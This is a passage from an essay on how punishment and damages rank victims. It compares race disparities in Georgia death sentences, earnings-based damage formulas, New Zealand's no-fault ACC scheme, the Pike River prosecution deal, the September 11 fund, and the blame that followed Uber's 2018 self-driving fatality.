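Georgia's law also ranked victims openly. Killing a police officer, a firefighter or a judge in connection with their duties counted as an aggravating circumstance, which could make a murderer eligible for the death penalty. Few people took this as an insult to everyone else, because these jobs expose people to particular danger. Baldus thought the officer's death had decided the case. In *Race-of-Victim Disparities and the "Level Up" Problem* (2020), the law professor Aya Gruber recalls him telling her, "He killed a cop, we were never going to win."

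### From sentence to execution

Appeals did not correct the difference. Phillips and Marceau (2019), in *Whom the State Kills*, followed the defendants in Baldus's data to the end of their cases. Georgia executed 22 of the 972 who had killed a white victim and 2 of the 1,503 who had killed a black victim, a rate about 17 times as high. The exact ratio depends on very few executions, and two more for killing black victims would have halved it. But Phillips and Marceau found that the victim's race still helped to predict executions after they controlled for other factors. Nationally, the Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp* reports that 78 percent of the 1,473 executions since the decision were for murders of white victims, although more black people than white people were murdered.

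Texas may be an exception. Gruber describes a study by Petrie and Coverdill of prisoners sentenced to death there between 1974 and 2009. It found no racial difference between those the state executed and those who won relief in court. Hundreds of the prisoners were still awaiting execution, so a difference could have appeared later. Petrie and Coverdill attributed the result partly to narrow rules about who could face the death penalty and to limits on what jurors could decide. If they were right, unequal treatment depends heavily on how much discretion officials and jurors have.

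### Experiments that found little difference

*Sinners and Saints* (2018), an experiment on mock jurors, found that the victim's social standing had no direct or indirect effect on the sentence. The 305 participants, all Americans willing to consider the death penalty, decided the sentence in an imaginary murder trial. Some read a statement about the effect of the murder that described a victim of high standing, others read one that described a victim of low standing, and the rest read no such statement. Evidence about the impact of the defendant's execution, however, improved jurors' opinions of him and reduced the number of death sentences, whatever his standing.

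This result counts against the idea that jurors punish in proportion to a victim's prestige. It is weaker evidence about race, because standing here meant a person's place in the community. Participants who read an explicit description of a low-status victim may also have taken care not to hold that status against the victim. And they judged cases in which a prosecutor had already asked for death. In Georgia, much of the difference arose earlier, when prosecutors decided which killings to treat as capital cases.

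In *Equal before the (expressive power of) law?*, Goerges, Lane and colleagues (2023) asked whether a law creates the same disapproval regardless of who breaks it or whom the act affects. About 4,000 people in Texas and Florida read about acts just inside or just outside a legal limit, such as driving with a blood alcohol level slightly below or slightly above it. They rated how appropriate most people would find the act, and could earn a bonus by giving the most common answer. Because the acts were almost identical apart from their legality, a sudden drop in the ratings at the limit showed the effect of the law.

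Laws generally made acts seem less appropriate, but in only one of the 12 stories did the effect clearly differ by race or gender. People judged an illegal gun purchase more harshly when the buyer was a black man than when he was a white man. Only four stories varied the person affected by the act. In two, a manager paid a cleaner slightly more or less than the minimum wage. The cleaner was a man or a woman in one and a black or white woman in the other. The other two stories concerned an employee's parental leave and a student's sexual partner near the age of consent. None of the four involved a death, and none measured how much punishment people wanted. The results suggest that people can understand a law as protecting everyone equally even where officials enforce it unequally, but they do not show that unequal enforcement has no effect on victims' standing.

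### What a death costs

Damages rank victims more openly than sentences do. Suppose that a driverless taxi kills a banker who earned $150,000 a year and a cleaner who earned $30,000. Both were 40 and would have worked for another 25 years, and each would have spent a quarter of the money on herself and the rest on her family. A simple formula for what each family has lost is:

loss = E × (1 − c) × [1 − (1 + r)^−n] / r

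E is yearly earnings, c is the share that the victim would have spent on herself and n is the number of working years left. The rate r, here 2 percent, is the return the family can earn by investing a lump sum, minus the growth of wages. The last part of the formula comes to about 19.5. The banker's family has lost $112,500 a year, or about $2.2 million in all, and the cleaner's family has lost $22,500 a year, or about $440,000. Courts may add money for other losses, such as companionship, but if both families receive the same addition, the difference is still nearly $1.8 million.

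Defenders of this method can say that it measures what each family lost, not what each woman was worth. The formula gives nothing for a retired person, and nobody concludes that her death did not matter. But Hershovitz cannot rely on this answer alone. If a small fine signaled to the Jacques that the wrong done to them was minor, a small award might signal something similar to the cleaner's family. He would have to separate the part of an award that replaces income from the part that expresses how serious the wrong was, but the public usually hears only the total.

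The difference can also affect who gets protected. Suppose spending $1 million on better sensors would prevent one death in a district. The company would avoid paying $2.2 million in lost earnings if the person saved were a banker, but only $440,000 if she were a cleaner. A company concerned only with these payments would install the sensors where bankers lived. A court that applied the Hand formula and counted only lost earnings might find that the company had taken reasonable care in the cleaners' district without the sensors.

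### The dispute over earnings tables

Estimates of lost income can also differ for two people with the same salary. Forensic economists base these estimates on statistical tables of wages, life expectancy and years in work. *Valuing the Lives of Plaintiffs of Color in Tort Law* describes how experts start with national average wages for men and women in each occupation, then adjust them. In an example from PropertyCasualty360's *It's Hard to Have a Discussion About This* (2022), a drunk driver kills a 30-year-old fast-food manager who earned $60,000 a year, and the estimate of lost wages depends on the manager's race and sex.

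For example, under the formula, if a table predicted 33 more years of work for one such manager and 28 for another, their families' losses would come to about $1.08 million and $960,000. The effect can be greater for children, whom Owens (2024) takes as a test case, because a child has no earnings of her own to set against the averages for her group.

Defenders of the tables argue that damages should reflect what would probably have happened, and that group averages improve the prediction. Critics reply that the averages contain the effects of past discrimination. If employers have underpaid black women, a court that relies on the resulting figures makes it cheaper to kill a black girl who might have been paid more fairly. The tables also treat race as a clear fact about a person. In *McMillan v. City of New York*, a lawyer asked the expert who had used race-based statistics how he knew the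 injured man was black (Mallery, 2023). The expert had no acceptable answer, and Judge Jack Weinstein refused to let the man's race reduce his estimated life expectancy.

In 2019, California forbade courts to reduce damages for lost earnings because of race, gender or ethnicity. *California Bars the Calculation of Tort Damages Based on Race, Gender and Ethnicity* (Engstrom and Rabin, 2019) explains that the law was the first of its kind. A 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress would have the Secretary of Labor develop guidance for tables that leave out race and gender. A bill in the New York State Legislature would go further by also forbidding reductions because of age or disability, and any reduction based on statistical tables alone.

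Most of these reforms would not close the gap between what the banker's family and the cleaner's family receive. *Valuing Black Lives* expressly does not challenge, in its constitutional argument, the idea that the value of a life varies with earning potential. Because black workers earn less on average, their families would still tend to receive less, even from courts that never used race-based tables.

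The tables reduce the damages for women's deaths because women earn less on average, but Glaeser and Sacerdote found that killing a woman brought a longer sentence. Damages and sentences therefore cannot both be straightforward measures of how much society values women. For black victims, by contrast, damages are lower and sentences are shorter.

### Whether unequal blame is a reason to give up blame

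Opponents of blame can argue that it is a poor way to affirm victims' equal worth. Hampton wanted punishment to show that the victim was the wrongdoer's equal, but a court that halves the sentence when the victim is black suggests that the victim is not. In Bilz's experiment with the diplomat, a foreign court's conviction raised the standing of the victim's whole group, so there is reason to fear that repeated leniency could lower it. A fund that paid the same amount for every death would at least avoid treating some victims as worth less than others.

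Defenders of blame can answer that the objection relies on their own view. Brennan's complaint about the devaluation of black lives makes sense only because people take punishment as a sign of the victim's worth. If they didn't, the families of black victims would have no reason to feel insulted when killers were punished lightly. On this view, the remedy is to blame people equally for equal wrongs.

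Unequal punishment can be unjust even if it carries no message, but a racial pattern in punishment also adds an insult. Baldus's evidence suggests that McCleskey faced execution partly because of his victim's race, which had nothing to do with his guilt. And when people who kill members of one group receive lighter sentences, that group may get less protection from the law. If a state chose by lottery which murderers to execute, it would be unfair to the prisoners, but no racial group would have reason to think that the state despised it. A racial pattern does give a group that reason. The evidence of inequality therefore supports the claim that blame has a meaning, but it also casts doubt on whether courts can be trusted to convey the right one.

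Making blame more equal can also make it harsher. The law professor Randall Kennedy, whom Gruber discusses, pointed out that a state could remove the difference in death sentences by executing fewer killers of white people or more killers of black people. Gruber opposes the death penalty and fears that officials would "level up" by choosing the second option. She had already warned in *Equal Protection Under the Carceral State* (2018) that concern about unequal punishment can lead to mandatory minimum sentences. California's damages law also levels up, since it only forbids reductions, but there defendants and their insurers pay more and nobody spends longer in prison.

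A pure no-fault scheme would treat victims equally by blaming nobody for any death. This would not satisfy Hampton, who cared about the victim's standing relative to the wrongdoer. The scheme might also pay victims different amounts, as the fund for victims of the September 11 attacks did by taking lost earnings into account.

In the Georgia figures, race mattered most where prosecutors and juries had a real choice, which suggests that limiting discretion is another option. If a public body had to investigate every death caused by a driverless vehicle against the same published criteria, it could not ignore the cleaner's death just because her family had no lawyer or her neighbourhood had no influence. Its investigators might still judge some companies too gently, but anyone could compare their findings across victims. Baldus had to spend years reconstructing that kind of comparison from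 the records of individual trials.

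## What happened where payment was separated from fault

If paying victims regardless of fault leads people to value them less, the effect should be visible in places that have paid this way for years. New Zealand has done so for most accidental injuries since 1974. The United States has done so for particular groups, including people injured by vaccines and the families of those killed in the attacks of 11 September 2001.

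Most research on these schemes is about what claimants wanted and whether they got it. These findings matter to families like Joan Pell's, but they are not evidence of what the public thinks of victims. A widow can bitterly resent a scheme even if everyone in her country honours her husband, or be satisfied with it even if the people around her have stopped caring how others get hurt.

### How New Zealand pays for accidents

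New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, a state insurer, pays for treatment and replaces most of an injured person's lost earnings, whoever caused the accident. The money comes from taxes and from levies on employers, workers and vehicle owners. In return, people lost the right to sue for compensation over injuries the scheme covers. They may still sue for exemplary damages, which punish a defendant, but only if the defendant meant to cause harm or knowingly ran the risk of it. They may also sue over losses outside the scheme, such as damaged property. The state can still prosecute, and a criminal court can order an offender to pay the victim.

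If the taxi had killed Joan in Auckland, ACC would have helped to pay for her funeral and supported anyone who depended on her earnings. Her family could not have sued the company for compensation, even if its managers had carelessly put off a repair. A coroner might have explained how she died, but the family would have had to rely on a prosecutor for a finding of guilt.

Patients injured by medical care can seek accountability separately from compensation. According to MDedge's *New Zealand offers no fault insurance model*, a Health and Disability Commissioner has handled complaints about care since 1994. The commissioner can investigate, mediate or arrange for someone to help the patient complain, and decides which cases may go on to disciplinary proceedings. Complaining is free. The commissioner does not award compensation, but patients who complain can also claim it from ACC.

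New Zealand ran its no-fault compensation scheme for two decades before it had a commissioner. Parliament created the office after an inquiry into an Auckland hospital where doctors, as part of a study, had not treated women who had precancerous changes. The scandal was about consent and the power of doctors more than compensation, but it suggests that paying for injuries had not removed the demand for someone to investigate them.

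The medical part of the scheme also once depended partly on fault. In the 1990s, patients could claim for a "medical error", meaning that someone had failed to provide a reasonable standard of care, or for a rare and severe result of proper treatment. Until a reform in 2005, officials sometimes had to judge a doctor's conduct to decide a claim.

### What injured patients asked for

An American patient who wants an explanation usually has to sue for money to get one, so it is hard to tell which of the two she wanted. Patients in New Zealand can claim money from ACC and separately ask the commissioner for an explanation. This let Marie Bismark, who has advised the commissioner on legal matters, and her colleagues compare 582 ACC claims with 254 complaints to the commissioner over injuries caused by care in public hospitals in 1998.

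In 154 of the complaints, there was enough detail to show what the writer wanted. Half of these writers asked for changes that would protect other patients, mostly changes to the way the hospital worked. About a third wanted an explanation, and a tenth an apology. Only 12 percent wanted anyone disciplined or punished, and 18 percent mentioned compensation, although the commissioner could not award any.

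Bereaved families were much more likely to complain than to claim. A third of the complaints concerned a death, compared with 4 percent of the claims. Of 48 people who complained after losing a relative or friend, 28 said they wanted to protect others, and four wanted a clinician punished. Scoop's *Complaints inspired by concern for future patients* quotes a woman whose mother had died of undiagnosed liver cancer: "I miss my mum immensely and do this in her memory." Many families had little to claim, because after a death ACC paid for little more than the funeral unless the person had supported dependants. The figures therefore don't show that families would have turned down a large sum.

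These letters fit Kiener's account of answerability better than Hampton's account of punishment. Many of those who wanted an explanation asked whether they could have done anything to prevent the injury. A good answer could relieve them of blame without placing it on a doctor. But someone who asks a hospital to change usually thinks it did something wrong, and Hershovitz could say that these families wanted the wrong recognised, even if they didn't want revenge.

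Few injured patients used either route. More than 50,000 people were harmed by their care in New Zealand's hospitals that year, though not all of them qualified for compensation. A second study by Bismark and her colleagues, *Claiming behaviour in a no-fault system of medical injury*, linked claims to a sample of patients' records to find out who had not claimed. According to Scoop's *Kiwis reluctant to claim compensation*, only a small proportion of eligible patients received compensation, and vulnerable groups were the least likely to claim. The same is true of lawsuits. Even a scheme that offers everyone the same entitlement can still leave out poorer families more often than richer ones.

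In a later study of complaints to such commissions about informed consent, Bismark and her colleagues found that fewer than one in ten people who wanted a sanction got one. In 2017, Moore and Mello wrote in *Improving reconciliation following medical injury* that patients' experiences of New Zealand's alternatives to malpractice suits were still not well understood. They interviewed 62 injured patients, along with hospital administrators and lawyers, to learn what helps the two sides reconcile.

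All of this research is about what patients and their families wanted. A New Zealander who read about a botched operation might have thought better or worse of the patient than an American would, but there would be no way to tell from the letters.

### The bargain over Pike River

On 19 November 2010, explosions at the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand killed 29 men, while two others survived. The miners' dependants could claim support from ACC whatever the courts decided, but the state still had to decide whether to prosecute anyone. The Supreme Court of New Zealand's *Anna Elizabeth Osborne and Sonya Lynne Rockhouse v WorkSafe New Zealand* (2017) details how payment and prosecution became linked.

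A year after the disaster, the workplace safety regulator, now called WorkSafe, charged the mining company, its chief executive Peter Whittall and a drilling contractor. Whittall was the only individual charged. Eight of the twelve charges against him concerned his part in the company's failures, mainly over methane and ventilation. The other four alleged that he had failed in his own duty as an employee to avoid harming others. WorkSafe did not have to prove that he had caused the deaths, and did not try to. He pleaded not guilty.

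The contractor pleaded guilty, and the judge fined it NZ$46,800, though she found no proven link between its failures and the explosions. The mining company was in receivership by then and offered no real defence. In 2013 the judge convicted it on nine charges and found that its failures had caused the explosions. She said the company had been under extreme pressure to produce coal and had not given priority to safety. She fined it NZ$760,000 and ordered it to pay NZ$110,000 to each of the 29 families and the two survivors, NZ$3.41 million in all, but it never paid.

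A court had therefore already declared that the company was to blame. The families did not stop there, which suggests that they needed more than a public finding against a named defendant. The company was insolvent, and nobody had yet decided whether any of the people who ran it had broken the law.

The case against Whittall was soon the only one left. In July 2013 the police announced they would not bring manslaughter charges because they could not prove that any individual's actions had led to the explosion. They had enough evidence for a lesser charge of criminal nuisance, but thought it unnecessary while WorkSafe was prosecuting. The relatives could not bring a private prosecution for the safety breaches because WorkSafe had already filed charges.

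Before the police announcement, WorkSafe's lawyer had approached Whittall's lawyer, hoping for a guilty plea. After the announcement, Whittall's lawyer instead offered a "voluntary" payment of $3.41 million to the families and survivors if WorkSafe dropped all twelve charges. The money would come from the directors' insurance, which was also paying for Whittall's defence. His lawyer warned that the families would get far less if the case continued. Whittall also offered to meet the families in private and express his sympathy.

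WorkSafe's officials worried that accepting Whittall's offer would look like "chequebook justice", but they saw no other way to get the families their money. They also expected a trial to last 16 to 20 weeks, with important witnesses out of reach, and to end in a fine of tens of thousands of dollars at most. A royal commission had already reported on the disaster. The officials didn't consult the families, because with so many people involved the news might get out and Whittall might withdraw the offer. In December 2013 WorkSafe offered no evidence, and the judge dismissed the charges. She denied that Whittall had bought his way out and described the payment as "an acknowledgement from the directors that the company failed the 29 men".

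Two of the relatives, Anna Osborne, whose husband Milton died in the mine, and Sonya Rockhouse, whose son Ben died there, asked the courts to declare WorkSafe's decision unlawful. Their lawyer called the bargain "unprecedented, unprincipled and unlawful", according to the World Socialist Web Site (2017), a partisan outlet critical of the authorities. The women lost in the High Court and the Court of Appeal. The Court of Appeal accepted that the official in charge had made his decision with a "fair and honest mind" and that there had been no bargain.

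In November 2017 all five judges of the Supreme Court found that the charges had been dropped in exchange for money. They held that a prosecutor may not make such a bargain, even if the money goes to the victims and the prosecutor has other good reasons to stop. An offender who makes amends after admitting guilt, or after a conviction, may receive a lighter sentence. But a public prosecutor acts "on behalf of the community in vindication of law", and the rule of law suffers if "accountability and punishment for public wrongs turns on the means of the defendant". The court also doubted that the royal commission could substitute for a trial, since nobody had asked it to assess individual guilt.

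The women had asked only for a declaration because it was too late to revive the prosecution. The court ruled that WorkSafe had acted unlawfully. It did not rule on Whittall's guilt, and no court had tested the charges against him.

In *Pike River*, the lawyer Penny Pepperell (2017) sees the litigation as driven by a "primal need" to hold a "natural person", and not just a company, accountable for a tragedy. That fits the two women's case, but nobody can say how many of the other families agreed with them, because WorkSafe didn't ask. The judge saw the payment as an admission that the company had failed the men, while the women saw it as the price of avoiding a trial. A payment to Joan's family could be just as ambiguous if it came with a promise not to investigate.

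New Zealand's no-fault compensation scheme, ACC, did not make people indifferent to the victims of the Pike River mine explosion. The scheme had existed for 36 years by then, yet the government appointed a royal commission, created a new regulator and replaced the safety law. New Zealand Law Society's *WorkSafe fully accepting of Supreme Court decision* reports that WorkSafe's chief executive gave the families' commitment to their loved ones as a reason for the changes. HRM Online's *Case against former Pike River Mine CEO dismissed* describes a growing debate about whether to make corporate manslaughter an offence. If regard for victims includes a demand for prevention, the disaster seems to have strengthened that regard.

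But 29 deaths in one disaster attract more attention than a single death on a side street. New Zealand's safety laws also still allowed prosecution, so the public was not reacting to payment alone.

### The September 11 fund

In the United States, Congress created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund eleven days after the attacks, in a law meant mainly to save the airlines from collapse. The law capped each airline's liability at its insurance coverage. Families who claimed from the fund had to give up the right to sue anyone except those who had knowingly taken part in the attacks. The law forbade the fund's administrator, the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, to consider who else might be liable.

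A simplified version of his formula for a death is:

award = L + $250,000 + $100,000 × d − C

L is the income the family lost, d is the number of survivors who counted as a spouse or dependant, and C is what the family received from sources such as life insurance. The fund calculated L from the victim's after-tax income, much as a court calculates lost earnings. Feinberg's staff normally ignored any income above $231,000 a year, which only 2 percent of Americans earned, but made exceptions for some families.

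Suppose the banker and the cleaner whose lost earnings came to about $2.2 million and $440,000 had each left a husband and two children. Each family would receive another $550,000 for losses that have no market price, such as the victim's suffering. Leaving aside tax and insurance, the banker's family would get $2.75 million and the cleaner's $990,000. With the flat sums added, the banker's family would get less than three times as much as the cleaner's instead of five times as much, though the gap in dollars would stay the same.

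*Final Report*, by Feinberg, Biros and colleagues, records awards to the families of 2,880 people, 97 percent of those eligible. The awards ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million, with a median of about $1.68 million. The total would have been about 40 percent higher without deductions for insurance and other payments. Running the scheme cost just over 1 percent of what it paid out, partly because Feinberg and his firm worked without a fee.

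The fund also let families speak, which many proposals for AI funds don't provide for. In about two thirds of the death claims, it held at least one hearing where relatives could talk about the person they had lost and argue for a larger award without being cross-examined. But the hearings were about the victims and their families, so they could not establish how the hijackers had got onto the planes.

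### Unequal awards and equal lives

The formula caused a lot of anger. Feinberg and colleagues recall the kind of question a firefighter's widow would ask on learning that a stockbroker's widow would get more: "Why are you demeaning the value of his life?" Other families complained that the fund was punishing them for having bought life insurance. Removing blame from compensation evidently doesn't always remove the insult, because people can still take the payment as a judgement of someone's worth.

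Feinberg's view shifted during 2004. In July, he called the choice between equal and unequal awards "a close call" in a Los Angeles Times article, *Imperfect Calculus for the Value of Lives*, and suggested three or four bands based on income. By the final report, he thought that paying every family the same had "much to recommend it". It would be quicker, would spare officials from guessing what a dead person might have earned, and might cause less division. He admitted that the same sum would mean more to a waiter's family than to a banker's, and called the result "rough justice". He also thought families should keep the right to sue if Congress chose a modest flat sum.

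The law professor Anthony Sebok disagreed, arguing in *The Post-September 11 Compensation of Different Victim Groups* (Sebok, 2004) that equal awards would probably have made the fund much less successful. His objection has some force, because the fund had to attract people who might otherwise have sued, and the families of high earners had the most to gain in court. A commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2004) suggested avoiding this problem by letting families take the fund's money and still sue, with the fund's payment reduced by whatever they won.

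Evidence of what the public wanted is mixed. In a TIME/CNN poll taken while Feinberg was explaining the scheme to families, 86 percent of respondents said that every family should receive the same amount. But *Victim Compensation Funds and Tort Litigation Following Incidents of Mass Violence*, by Heaton, Waggoner and Morikawa, reports that Deborah Hensler analysed comments on the fund's rules and found that victims and members of the public preferred awards based on economic loss. People who commented on federal regulations were probably less typical of the public than people who answered a poll. If the poll is the better guide, most Americans thought the government should treat the dead as equals, and the fund's formula had not persuaded them otherwise, though the poll came too early to show whether years of unequal awards later did.

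### What families gave up by not suing

For *Framing the Choice Between Cash and the Courthouse* (2008), the law professor Gillian Hadfield surveyed or interviewed more than 150 people who were injured or lost relatives in the attacks. *Choosing Cash or the Courthouse* (Craig 2008) reports that only a quarter of those surveyed thought the terrorists bore more than half of the responsibility. Respondents also held airport security firms, the intelligence agencies and President George W. Bush responsible, and for them the fund left the question of blame unanswered.

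More than half of those who chose the fund found the decision difficult, and nearly half of all claims arrived in the last month of the two years allowed. The main reason for choosing it was to avoid the emotional distress of a lawsuit. Families also wanted to be paid sooner, or doubted that a lawsuit would achieve anything. Some saw the payment as hush money, including one who wrote, "We got money because they didn't want us to sue."

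Hadfield concluded that these families had given up more than a chance of higher damages. They had wanted to find out what happened and make it public, to see a public finding against those responsible, and to help ensure that something changed. Many regarded this as their duty as citizens. Bismark's complainants in New Zealand wanted similar things, but could ask for them without giving up money.

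Elizabeth and Stephen Alderman disagreed about whether to take money from the victims fund. In Marketplace's *Victims fund can't match loss* (2006), Elizabeth explains that she wanted accountability and feared that taking the money would end her chance of getting it. Stephen wanted to take the money and do some good with it. They considered divorcing so that he could claim from the fund while she pursued accountability, until a lawyer friend told them to forget it.

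Most claimants did not regret choosing the fund over a lawsuit. Heaton and colleagues note that 10 percent of the claimants in Hadfield's survey regretted it and another 25 percent were unsure. In a separate survey by Brian Bornstein and Susan Poser, 7 percent thought they had chosen wrongly and 29 percent were unsure. Hadfield reached only 10 of the roughly 100 people who had sued, too few to compare the two groups. By 2008 all but six of the lawsuits had settled.

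A national commission also investigated the attacks. It had the power to demand documents and testimony, but it did not aim to assign individual blame. It published its report in July 2004, after the December 2003 deadline for claims, so families had to decide whether to give up their lawsuits before they could read its findings.

The timing suggests an inexpensive improvement. If a fund had paid Joan's family and investigators had then examined the taxi company's records, the family could have learned whether they had grounds to sue before deciding whether to do so. Injured patients in New Zealand can do roughly this by complaining to the commissioner, although they cannot sue for compensation afterwards. About a quarter of those who complained also claimed from ACC, and neither decision ruled out the other. By contrast, the September 11 families had to give up a lawsuit to be paid, and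 officials in the Pike River case gave up a prosecution to get the families a payment.

Heaton and colleagues tested how far a compensation fund can replace lawsuits. They asked 1,558 American adults to imagine that a gunman at a concert had injured a friend or relative. The researchers randomly varied whether there was a compensation fund, how much the victim had lost and how much the fund paid. People were less likely to want to sue if the fund paid, even when they could take the money and still sue. The effect depended on the share of the loss that the payment covered rather than on the size of the payment. But a substantial number would have sued even after full compensation for the economic loss. Some feared further costs, and others wanted those responsible held to account.

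The respondents were members of the public rather than victims, so the survey suggests that ordinary people still want accountability on behalf of someone they care about after a fund has paid. However, they were thinking about a friend or relative and might care much less about a stranger. The researchers also did not ask what respondents thought of the victim.

### Vaccine injuries and a drone strike

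The American programme for vaccine injuries makes it easier to preserve a claim in court. It began in 1988, after lawsuits had driven some manufacturers out of the market. FindLaw's *The final rules for the September 11 Victims Compensation Fund* groups it with workers' compensation as a no-fault alternative to litigation. Claimants file against the federal government, not the manufacturer. They need not show that anyone was careless, but they may have to argue that the vaccine caused the injury. They can reject the outcome and sue the manufacturer, but the law limits what they can sue for.

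The programme pays $250,000 for a death, whatever the person earned or might have earned. The award is therefore the same for a banker's child and a cleaner's child, which it would not be under the earnings tables that American courts have used. The programme is still a poor test of whether people have less regard for victims when no one is blamed, because the public has argued for decades about whether vaccines are dangerous. People may distrust a family's claim because they want to defend vaccination, or support it because they oppose vaccination, rather than because no one was found at fault.

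Armies also pay without accepting legal liability. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had mistaken Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, for an Islamic State attacker. It first defended the strike, then admitted it was a tragic mistake. In October the Pentagon offered the family condolence payments and said it would help relatives who wanted to move to the United States. An Air Force review found errors but no violation of the law, and in December the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone.

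The relatives wanted accountability as well as compensation and a safe place to live. Ahmadi's brother Emal, whose young daughter died in the strike, said that an apology was not enough and that the United States should find out who was responsible. He and others called for punishment.

As at Pike River, relatives did not accept payment as a substitute for an answer from the people who had made the decisions. Officials publicly acknowledged the mistake, but the family still felt that nobody had answered for it. The family's feelings don't show what Americans thought of the dead. If Americans soon forgot them, the war, the distance and the victims' nationality could all explain it, and many may have given little thought to Afghan civilians before the strike.

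### Why public regard is hard to trace

None of the studies discussed here compares public opinion of victims before and after a scheme began. Each scheme's history would also make such a comparison difficult. New Zealand changed in many other ways after 1974, and its public health service and welfare benefits also affect how people regard someone who cannot work. The nation mourned the September 11 victims, and everyone knew that terrorists had murdered them. The missing findings of fault concerned people who might have prevented the attacks. We can therefore learn little from the public honour given to these victims about how people would regard Joan if nobody were publicly blamed for her death.

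These cases do not prove whether no-fault schemes lowered people's regard for victims. Although there was no outcry, people might value victims a little less without ever saying so, particularly if the scheme had existed all their lives.

American car insurance might provide a better test. Several states adopted no-fault schemes in the 1970s, and some later returned to fault-based law while their neighbours kept their existing rules. If researchers could find old surveys on attitudes to people injured in crashes, they could check whether opinion moved differently in the states that changed their rules. But most of these schemes let people with serious injuries sue, so the results would apply more to minor injuries than to deaths.

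An experiment about a death like Joan's would be easier to run, but it would show only people's immediate reactions to a single case. To find out whether attitudes toward people injured by machines change over years, a government planning a fund for AI injuries would need to survey the public before the fund makes its first payment and repeat the survey afterwards.

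## How far fault-based law has assigned blame for deaths involving AI

A no-fault fund deprives a family of a public finding of wrongdoing only if they would otherwise have got one. Few lawsuits over deaths involving AI have been litigated to the end, but enough have settled or reached a verdict to show what bereaved families have received so far.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was 49 and had no home address. Tilley uses the crash to argue for strict liability. The fullest public account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB found that the probable cause was that the car's operator was looking at her phone instead of the road.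 A television programme was streaming to her account throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact.

The board also listed Uber's failings as contributing causes and traced them to an "inadequate safety culture". Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. During tests, Uber disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated the crash with that braking switched on, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber had originally put two people in each car but later removed one, and it rarely checked the recordings from the cameras pointed at its operators. It also trained operators to watch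 for the jaywalkers that its software could not anticipate. On Kauppinen's test, Uber could not credibly deny, given this record, that it had let pedestrians bear a danger it knew about.

The most detailed public criticism of Uber came from the NTSB, which works outside fault-based law. The NTSB does not "assign fault or blame", and federal law forbids using its reports in a lawsuit for damages. A country with a no-fault fund could have a similar agency.

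The report appeared 20 months after the crash, too late to help Herzberg's family decide whether to settle, which they had done within 11 days. Their lawyer said only that "the matter has been resolved", according to *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* (Vanian, 2018). Insurance Journal's *Uber Settles with Family of Victim of Driverless Accident* (2018) reported that Herzberg's husband and daughter would make no further comment. Before the settlement, her stepdaughter had said that no amount of money would bring her back, TechSpot reported. On Hershovitz's view, the settlement may still have vindicated Herzberg in the eyes of those who knew its terms, but the public could not tell whether Uber was accepting that it had wronged her or paying to avoid a trial.

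On the first anniversary of Herzberg's death, her husband and daughter sued the city of Tempe and the state of Arizona. They had already accused the city of failing to "exercise reasonable care" around the place where she died, according to KTAR, a local news outlet. A decorative brick pattern on the median there looked like a footpath, although signs directed pedestrians to use the crosswalk. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks.

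### One defendant

The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber, so it asked Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county, to decide whether to bring charges. Polk (2019) wrote in a March letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons. She sent the case back so that the first office could consider other charges, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen.

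Streetsblog's *Uber Got Off the Hook for Killing a Pedestrian* (2019) read the decision as a signal that technology companies could take egregious risks without punishment. Polk may simply have thought she could not prove a crime, but she did not publicly explain her reasoning.

Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that such a crash was "not a question of if but when" once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, and that the company should share the blame.

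Vasquez's lawyers also disputed what she had been looking at. They said the television programme was playing on her own phone, on the passenger seat, while she was checking a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone. Because of the plea, no jury had to choose between the two accounts. Which account is true affects how much blame Uber deserves, since on the defence's account she was checking work messages when she should have been watching the road.

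### The moral crumple zone

Susienka's warning about "moral crumple zones" may describe what happened to Vasquez. The idea comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that an operator with little control over an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, but this protects the technology and the people behind it.

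Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps supplying cooling water. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had ignored recurrent problems with the filters that set off the crisis. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but she objects that the public concentrated on them and overlooked the mistakes of the designers, managers and regulators.

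Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not see the error, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the story reached the press. She infers that crumple zones are most likely to form just after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has had time to investigate.

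Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that she would not rule out charges against the operator, Vasquez. The focus of press coverage also moved from Uber to Vasquez within days, according to MIT Technology Review. This fits the experiments in which people blamed the human more than the machine when both had made errors.

Other facts fit Elish's idea of a crumple zone less well. Vasquez had a better chance to prevent the death than the operators at Three Mile Island had to prevent the meltdown, because she needed only to look up and brake. She was also breaking a company rule if she was watching television. And the NTSB described in detail how the software had failed and how Uber had mismanaged the tests, whereas in a typical crumple zone, according to Elish, people treat the technology as faultless.

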